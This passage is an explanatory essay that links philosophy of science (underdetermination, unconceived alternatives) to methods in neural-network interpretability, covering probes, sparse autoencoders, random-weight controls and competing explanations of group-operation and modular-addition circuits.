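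Laudan and Leplin also argue that a theory can gain support from evidence it doesn't predict. The theory of continental drift implies that climates have changed greatly in most regions and that old rocks should show magnetism pointing in unexpected directions. The claim about climate implies nothing about magnetism. But when geologists found the magnetism, it supported continental drift and so indirectly supported the claim about climate. Two theories that predict exactly the same observations could therefore differ in support if only one of them followed from a wider, well-supported theory.

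In the earlier equation, this argument changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio at 1. It gives scientists a reason for those odds other than taste. It doesn't help with absolute velocity, however, because Newton's laws fit every value of u equally well and no wider theory favors one. Physicists eventually stopped asking what the value was, which seems better than choosing one.

Philosophers have also tried to construct equivalent rivals for every theory. André Kukla suggested, for example, that for any theory we can form the rival claim that the theory is false but all of its observable predictions are true. Laudan and Leplin denied that such a claim is a serious theory, since it explains nothing and depends on the original for every prediction. This objection doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, so anyone who wants to dismiss the rival has to give it a low prior probability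 and defend that choice.

### The best of a bad lot

Two theories can both be false even when the likelihood ratio between them is huge. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen used this point against philosophers who think that scientists should believe the best available explanation. Scientists can choose only among the explanations that someone has proposed, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, they need reason to think that the proposed explanations probably include the true one.

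Suppose the data have a probability of 0.02 under theory A and 0.0002 under theory B. They favour A over B by 100 to 1. If A and B were equally probable beforehand and there were no other possibilities, A would have a posterior probability of 99 per cent. But suppose there was also a theory C, which nobody had proposed and under which the data have a probability of 0.9. If the prior probabilities were 40 per cent for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, the posterior probability of A would be about 4 per cent, although the data would still favour A over B by 100 to 1.

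Peter Lipton replied in 1993 that scientists couldn't rank theories reliably if they were as bad at finding true ones as van Fraassen suggests. To rank two theories, scientists rely on background beliefs about instruments and the world, which they chose through earlier comparisons. If most of those beliefs were false, the present ranking would be unreliable. This is a fair point against someone who trusts scientists' rankings but thinks they have no special ability to find true theories. It is weaker when the background beliefs are as modest as Galileo's trust in his telescope, which didn't require a true theory of light.

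The worry about missing theories is much older than van Fraassen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that besides two conflicting hypotheses that fit the known facts, there were "probably a thousand more" that our minds are not suited to conceive. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued from history that this is a practical problem, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

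Stanford's main examples come from theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the child. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

The search for Vulcan also fits Stanford's argument. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers had several explanations of Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, with an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2, but this failed when tested against the Moon's motion. Astronomers could also look for planets and rings of dust near the Sun. But testing these explanations would not have led them to the right answer, because nobody had yet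 thought of treating gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Critics of Stanford point out that far more scientists are now looking for alternatives than in Darwin's day. He replies that this may not help, because today's research funders tend to prefer safe projects to unusual ones. It is hard to tell who is right, since we can't count the theories that no one has thought of.

His argument weakens the case for believing that a winning theory is true much more than it weakens the comparison between two stated theories. A new theory changes the ratio between two old ones only if it also changes the auxiliary assumptions behind them. Foucault's result still favours the wave theory of his time over Newton's particles combined with Newton's assumptions about water, but it doesn't favour waves over every possible particle theory. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in particles unlike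 any Newton had imagined, and the modern theory of those particles also predicts what Foucault found, that light travels more slowly in water than in air.

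## How theory enters measurements of a neural network's internals

Astronomers in 1919 had to decide whether a warm mirror had shifted the images of stars by a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Researchers who study neural networks don't have this worry, because they can read every number in a network exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers can also repeat an experiment with identical results and change any number at any step to see what happens.

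But the numbers alone don't explain why a network gives one answer rather than another. To explain that, researchers usually look for features, which are the properties that patterns of activations represent, such as "this text is in French". A feature rarely corresponds to a single neuron or weight. Theory enters when researchers infer features from the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers have to posit features and then look for them, as physicists did with particles they couldn't see.

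### Before anyone reads an activation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents how favourable a film review is. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes hundreds or thousands of activations for every token. The researcher has to choose a layer and decide whether to use the last token's activations or an average over the whole review. She also has to label each review positive or negative, which assumes every review is one or the other.

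Her choice of reviews limits what she can find. If all the positive reviews are of comedies and all the negative ones are of horror films, she can't tell a pattern that represents "positive" from one that represents "comedy". *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, makes the same point about sentiment and topic. It compares the two to a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

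Like the Aristotelian who never measured the string, the researcher lacks data she needs, and she can solve this by adding some negative reviews of comedies. The assumptions built into the instruments she uses next are harder to notice.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations a₁ to aₙ and computes

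w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

If the result is above zero, the probe classifies the review as "positive". Training adjusts the numbers w₁ to wₙ and b until the probe's outputs match the labels on a set of reviews, and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then tries the probe on new reviews. If it classifies most of them correctly, the property is decodable from that layer.

A linear probe can fail to detect a property even when a layer's activations fully determine it. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 0 or 1, and the property is present exactly when they are equal. Anyone who knew this rule could identify the property every time. But no straight line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right.

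A network may not use the information that a probe decodes from it. Joshi and colleagues discuss language models that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether a model will refuse. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both the refusal and the activations the probe reads. Changing those activations might then not affect whether the model refuses. The probe's success is evidence that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes it.

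Information can also be decodable just because it was in the input. Even a network with random weights produces different activations for a review containing "dreadful" than for one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn from the labels which is which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives, cites studies in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised representations of words and sentences. Suppose a probe has a 95 per cent chance of decoding sentiment if the network uses it, and a 90 per cent chance if the network merely preserves information about the words. The probe's success then favours the first hypothesis by only 1.06 to 1.

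### Harding's three tests

Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it passes three tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise them as follows:

1. Information: the activations carry enough information about the property for a probe to succeed.
2. Use: if someone removes this information by an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations, the network does worse at its task.
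3. Misrepresentation: if someone copies the information from an input that has the property into the activations for an input that lacks it, the network becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one that has it.

The last test reflects the idea that something can represent a fact only if it could also get that fact wrong. A thermometer that reads 38 °C for a healthy patient misrepresents her temperature, whereas a stone on the bedside table doesn't represent it. In the film example, the researcher could copy activations from a negative review into the model while it reads a positive one, and see whether the model describes the film as bad.

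These tests require much more than a successful probe. A pattern the network doesn't use would pass the first test but fail the other two. But a researcher still needs a theory to run them, because she has to decide which part of the activations carries the information. If she sets a whole layer to zero, the model will get worse at almost everything. If she removes only the direction her probe found, she may leave another copy of the information in place or also remove something about the topic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes networks in which other parts compensate for whatever a researcher removes, so a pattern can fail the test of use even though the network normally uses it.

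Harding's tests also need a property to test for. They can't turn up a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which it could do by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers look for these directions without using labeled data by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

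It has two parts. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. A decoder D then multiplies each latent by a fixed direction and adds up the results to reconstruct x. (Most versions also add constant terms, left out here.) Training makes the following quantity as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

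‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₛ).

The squared distance ‖x − Dz‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum of the latents, none of which can be negative, is a penalty that discourages using many of them at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

Anyone who uses this method to find a network's features assumes that features are linear, meaning that each has a fixed direction and their contributions add up. They also assume that only a few features are active at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this as their main example of theory-ladenness because a method without labels can seem free of human theory.

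The penalty can affect which latents an autoencoder learns. Suppose an image-processing network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), so that a red square produces the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two directions needs both latents at 1, which add up to 2. If it also has a direction for "red square", (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activations with one latent at 1.41. With λ at 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Training will therefore tend to produce a "red square" latent if the autoencoder has one to spare, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. Neither term of the formula depends on how the network later uses the activations.

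### What each design can find

Sparse autoencoders differ in how they set most of their latents to zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what several of these designs assume about how a network arranges its concepts.

| Design | Which latents stay above zero | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Any with a positive value | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
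| JumpReLU | Any above a threshold | The same |
| TopK | The k largest | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Those whose reference points lie nearest to the input | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE themselves. They tested all four on artificial data whose concepts they knew, because they had created them as clusters of points. In one experiment the points lay on a plane, and a straight line could cut off the clusters far from the centre but not the ones closer in. They scored each latent by how well it picked out one cluster, where 1 is perfect. (A latent that responds to every point in a cluster, and to twice as many points outside it, scores 0.5.) The best SpaDE latents scored 1 both on a cluster that a line could separate and on one that it couldn't. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents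 also scored 1 on the first cluster, but never more than 0.5 on the second.

Another experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could account for 80 per cent of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. The other designs could do so for nearly every cluster, because they could use more latents for the clusters that required them.

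Hindupur and colleagues built these data to violate the assumptions of the older designs, so the failure of those designs isn't surprising. They also trained autoencoders on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, as it processed photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's latents matched the classes best, and a few classes, such as French horns and gas pumps, each had a latent that matched perfectly. But an autoencoder scores well on this measure by finding the classes that people used to label the photographs, and the model may divide up the images differently. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose.

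The artificial data are enough to show that an autoencoder's design can make it miss a feature. If a ReLU autoencoder learns no latent for some concept, this is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. Similarly, a detector that recorded only muons could not have shown that neutral currents don't exist.

### Changing only the random seed

Even two autoencoders with the same design can learn different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights.

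Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine autoencoders trained from different seeds on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the others.

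Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Its paired latent in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction (cosine of about 0.1), so a researcher who had trained only that second autoencoder might never have listed this feature.

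Agreement also depends on the autoencoders' design. ReLU autoencoders with the penalty described above agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller ReLU autoencoders had found over 90 per cent of latents shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model really uses.

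Theory contributes to these differences, even though a random seed isn't a theory. The seed matters only because many sets of directions do about equally well on reconstruction and sparsity, the two criteria the researchers chose.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement is less serious than the percentages suggest. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they reflected groups of directions that did reappear. Autoencoders trained from different seeds therefore differ much more in their individual features than in which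 part of the activations they treat as important. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding, since a latent can be easy to describe and still make little difference to what the model does.

### Naming a latent

An autoencoder produces numbered latents, and someone has to say what each one means. There are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually give a language model some passages in which a latent was most active and ask it for a description. They can then test the description with a method called fuzzing, in which they mark words in a set of passages. The latent was active on the marked words in some passages but not in others, and a language model has to use the description to identify the passages where it was active. If the model does well, the description gets a high score.

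Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether high scores show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions they randomized every weight, and for others they kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomized the other weights. They also used the models as they were before any training. As a further control, they gave a trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that the same token was represented differently each time.

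For this last control, the descriptions did little better than chance. But the scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Several measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often close between the random and trained networks.

The latents found in random networks help explain this. One latent, in a network with entirely random weights, was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as representing people or entities with authority over something. A random network still gives a token similar activations each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that token, and a language model can usually produce some description of the examples.

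Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart with another measure. They took the passages in which a latent was most active and worked out what share pᵢ of its total activity fell on each token i. They then calculated the entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random models it tended to stay lower. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't by itself evidence of learned computation. Because of these differences, they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

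Some comparisons have come out differently. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. How informative a score is seems to depend on the model and the data, and researchers who don't run the comparison won't know whether their own scores distinguish a trained network from a random one.

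### Dead salmon in a language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after the dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs in a brain scanner. The researchers gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and checked whether any of these correlated with the reviews' labels, positive or negative. Several did, at a threshold that pure noise passes once in twenty tests. A simple probe also predicted the labels better than chance.

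The correlations, like the original salmon's apparent brain activity, arise by chance when many tests are run. According to the paper, correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe is a harder case. Random weights don't erase the difference between "dreadful" and "delightful", so the probe's success may be real, in which case correcting for chance won't remove it. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this success that the network had learned about sentiment.

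To avoid this mistake, the paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a network that can't contain the mechanism in question. A researcher can randomise the weights 20 times and repeat the analysis each time. If nothing had been learned, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 random ones. The paper reports a test of this kind on probes, in which some of the findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

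Besides using random weights as a comparison, researchers can randomise part of the network, shuffle the labels, use a half-trained version or rotate the activations. Each comparison tests a different claim, so a researcher has to know which claim she is testing before she can choose a comparison. For example, rotating a layer's activations scrambles the individual neurons but keeps every angle and distance. This can test the claim that a particular neuron stands for sentiment, but not whether a linear probe could decode sentiment from the layer, because a probe retrained on the rotated activations would do exactly as well as before.

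### The theory-free ideal

In 2023, the philosopher Mel Andrews criticised the "theory-free ideal", the hope that a network's features will emerge without any human assumptions, given enough data and the right algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, arguing that no method can learn from unlabelled data unless someone builds in assumptions about the data. Suppose a set of activations is spread equally in all directions. Any pair of axes at right angles describes it equally well, so a researcher can't tell which directions are the features without adding an assumption, such as sparsity.

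This is a convincing argument against the theory-free ideal, but it doesn't show that the results must favour whatever the researcher assumed. TopK is built on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions, and its reconstruction errors on the five clusters showed that this was false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the error left by the best explanation of the kind they allow. If the error is large, they should suspect the assumptions that define that kind. A small error is weaker evidence for those assumptions, because autoencoders also reconstruct the activations of random networks well.

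As with brain scans, an assumption biases the comparison only if the two sides disagree about it. Suppose one researcher thinks a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, and another thinks each day has its own direction. A method that looks for directions isn't neutral between them. A standard autoencoder, for example, will describe the circle as a collection of directions, because that is the only form its output can take.

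Another reason interpretation needs theory, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is that people have to understand the result. A good explanation therefore depends on the concepts its readers already have. This is a reason to explain a network in familiar concepts, but not a reason to think the network uses them.

### Are random networks as good as independent instruments?

Hacking's biologists trusted the dots in blood platelets because two microscopes that rely on different physics showed them in the same places. A researcher who analyses a random network instead uses the same instrument on a specimen that should lack the effect, as Wood did when he removed Blondlot's prism. She learns how often her method reports a feature when the network has learned nothing, but not whether it describes learned features correctly. For example, an autoencoder that combined "red" and "square" into one latent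 might still give very different results for trained and random networks.

The comparison also assumes that a feature found in the random network is a false positive. Heap and colleagues point out that a network with random weights still preserves, and perhaps sharpens, patterns already present in the text. An autoencoder that finds a latent for "Stark" may be correctly describing such a pattern. The result is a false positive only if someone claims that the network learned the feature.

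Researchers can also test an autoencoder on data whose features they already know, much as the biologists tested microscopes on grids that a technician had drawn. Heap and colleagues, following an earlier study, generated lists of 256 numbers from 512 known directions, with about five directions active at a time. With a suitable penalty and enough latents, the autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly. But the researchers had made these data linear and sparse. The biologists' grid was a better test in this respect, because the technician could draw it without assuming anything about electron microscopes.

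The closest equivalent to checking an observation with a second microscope is using a second method that makes different assumptions. A linear probe relies on labels and a sparse autoencoder relies on a sparsity penalty, so if both find the same direction for sentiment, bad labels or the sparsity penalty alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. But both methods look for directions in the same activations, so their agreement can't show that the network represents sentiment as a direction.

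A control that differs from the network in one respect is sometimes more useful than a random one. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that work through a problem by feeding their activations back in as input instead of writing out the steps. One such model, Coconut, had seemed to earlier researchers to consider several routes at once and gradually settle on the right one when answering questions that require following a chain of links. They attributed this to the feedback. Aswal and colleagues trained a model in the same way but replaced the feedback with fixed filler tokens, and it showed the same pattern. Another version kept the feedback but followed a different training schedule, and its pattern was reversed. Ordinary GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, so anyone using GPT-2 as the only control would have wrongly credited the feedback.

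Aswal and colleagues also removed the feedback steps from the trained Coconut models. Accuracy on the questions about links fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, so the model could answer them without the steps in which researchers had seen it searching. On arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

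## Testing rival explanations of the same network

In 2023 two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published incompatible explanations of how the network worked. Both teams could read every weight and activation, and they agreed on much of what they measured. A third team compared the explanations in 2024.

### Combining two shuffles

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The shuffles of five cards form a group called S₅. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives labels for two shuffles, x and y, and has to output the label for xy, the shuffle that has the same effect as doing y and then x. The labels are arbitrary, so the network has to learn from examples how shuffles combine.

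For every shuffle, neuron i stores a number lᵢ(x) to use when the shuffle is x and a number rᵢ(y) to use when it is y. The neuron adds the two numbers and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The score of a possible answer z is

Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)] + bias(z),

where uᵢ(z) is an output weight, and the answer with the highest score wins. After training, these networks get nearly all of the 14,400 pairs right. Any correct method of combining shuffles would predict that, so the answers alone can't show which method a network uses.

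### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. We can write a shuffle as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, with a one in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the card in position j to position i. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. A set of matrices with this property is called a representation of the group. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the proposed method has three steps:

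1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. Score each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

For these grids, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. If z is right, undoing z and then doing xy returns all five cards to their places, so the trace is 5. If z is wrong, at least two cards move and the trace is at most 3. (The networks use a four-by-four version whose trace is always one lower.)

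The evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' explanation looked strong. In their main network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. When they calculated the scores from only those two traces, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70 per cent. The tables of stored numbers could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, the number the two representations need.

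Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the top card in place. Its cosets split all 120 shuffles into sets of equal size. Here, one coset contains the shuffles that bring the second card to the top, another contains those that bring the third, and so on.

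One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the bottom card ends up on top. For x, it stores 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether x brings the card in position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the top. For y, it stores −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether y moves the bottom card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Suppose y moves the bottom card to position 4 and x then brings the card in position 4 to the top. The numbers are 2 and −2, which add up to zero. The total is zero only when the bottom card reaches the top, so a positive total rules that out. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their answers identify the shuffle.

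Stander and colleagues tested 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the shuffles of six cards. For over 99.2 per cent of the neurons, sorting the shuffles into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the stored numbers, and in the vast majority of these, almost no variation remained. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

### Evidence that fitted both accounts

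Stander and colleagues also found that the weights were concentrated on a few representations and that the scores followed the traces. But they argued that a network using cosets would produce the same results. In the card example, a network could score z by counting the cards that xy and z send to the same position. The same number of cards return to their places if someone undoes z and then does xy, so the count equals the trace. The network's scores will therefore follow the trace whether or not it multiplies any matrices, so the likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to 1.

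They thought other measurements favoured cosets. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. For neurons tied only to related subgroups, which often share a representation, the average was −0.2 per cent. They also changed the networks in several ways to test the coset account's predictions, and their confidence in it came from these interventions.

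In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The table gives the average accuracy after each intervention.

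| Intervention | Five-card shuffles | Addition with 53 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers stored for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects were in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered it especially strong evidence that absolute value worked better than ReLU, a result they thought the matrix account couldn't predict. Wu and colleagues explain it more generally: ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, and the t/2 parts cancel when the neurons are added up, so using |t| roughly doubles the gaps between scores. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed them is only weak evidence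 for it over other methods.

### A third account

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and every shuffle moves corners to corners. For five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

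The bottom-card neuron shows what this adds. Call its list of numbers a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). In the complete circuit, there is a neuron for each of the 25 questions about where a card ends up, and all of them use the same list. The account also fixes the output weights. Apart from scaling, the neuron that asks whether card j reaches position i has an output weight of −0.8 for answers that put it there and 0.2 for the rest. Adding up the 25 neurons gives

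score(z) = 8 − Σₖ ReLU[a(w(k)) − a(k)],

where w is the extra shuffle that someone would have to insert between y and x to make z the right answer, and w(k) is the position to which it moves the card in position k. If z is already right, w moves nothing and the score is 8. If z is wrong, w moves at least one card to a position with a higher number, so the score is 6 or less.

Chughtai and colleagues found that each stored number in this circuit is a combination of matrix entries, and Stander and colleagues found that it is constant on cosets. These findings don't make both accounts right. The matrix account doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the coset account allows many choices of stored numbers and output weights, some of which would work badly.

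The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of S₅ use matrices of the same size, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The common one needs at least 5 points and the rare one at least 10, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and then does the following:

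1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the ideal network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much of this margin the real network could lose by differing from the ideal one.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

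In the card example, the margin is 2. It is the same for every pair of shuffles because the score depends only on w, so the verifier needs to run the ideal network only once. Suppose that for some pair the real network scores the right answer at most 0.6 lower than the ideal network does, and every wrong answer at most 1.1 higher. The margin then shrinks by at most 1.7, so the right answer still scores highest. If the margin could shrink by 2.3, the proof wouldn't cover this pair, though the network might still get it right.

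The guarantee never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation the verifier receives. If the explanation is wrong, the ideal network will usually be unlike the real one, and the limit will be too large to prove anything. Anyone can get a perfect guarantee without an explanation by trying every pair, so a proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work than that.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while their own verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier's guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but hardly any network was near that average. About half had guarantees near 100 per cent, including 45 with at least 95 per cent, and most of the others had 0.

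When the researchers inspected the failures, they found many networks that didn't fit the explanation. In some, the list a differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. Although the researchers had used their own theory to build the test, they could still use the results to find where the theory was wrong.

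The coset account produced a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. Its ideal networks had positive margins, but the limits were far larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues say they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, though they report figures only for the coset account.

The failure of the coset proofs is weaker evidence than the success of the others. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for their rivals' account as well as their own, and they admit that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A defender of cosets could write a better verifier. If it gave a high guarantee, Wu and colleagues would have to accept it, because a valid verifier can't overstate a network's accuracy.

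Compact proofs have so far worked only for small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, say that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger ones. They mention forthcoming work on fine-tuning a network to match its explanation. That might make proofs easier, but the proofs would then be about the altered network.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition on a clock face is also a group operation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. In early 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a network had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It placed each number on a circle, so that a had the angle ωa, and combined the angles with formulas such as

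cos(ωa + ωb) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.

The network then scored each answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the sum. It did this for several values of ω, called frequencies, and added the scores. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is their matrix method in the special case where the matrices are rotations.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and described another, the pizza. A pizza network starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers on the circle to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 5, 10 + 11 and 1 + 8 all equal 9, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross,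 so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

When the number of hours is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The pizza's score for c is proportional to

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)),

and the first factor is close to zero for these pairs. As Wu and colleagues explain, this is why such a network needs several frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another.

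Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to a small change in the position of a and to the same change in the position of b. The responses should match in a pizza network, because averaging treats both numbers alike, but they should usually differ in a clock network, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other factor. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference a − b. It should be near 1 for a clock and much lower for a pizza. Networks that could learn how much attention to give each number tended to look like clocks, and those with fixed, equal attention looked like pizzas. Some networks seemed to use both methods.

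In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one algorithm. They think each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, called an approximate coset, and that several frequencies together leave only one. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. If a positive number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In a follow-up, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the activations of hundreds of circuits and concluded that clock and pizza networks represent numbers in equivalent ways.

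Networks can share this overall plan and still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Someone studying whether a network has trouble with nearly opposite numbers needs to know how much its scores depend on a − b, but someone studying how it combines frequencies may not need to know this. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how different two methods must be to count as two algorithms, and more measurements won't settle that.

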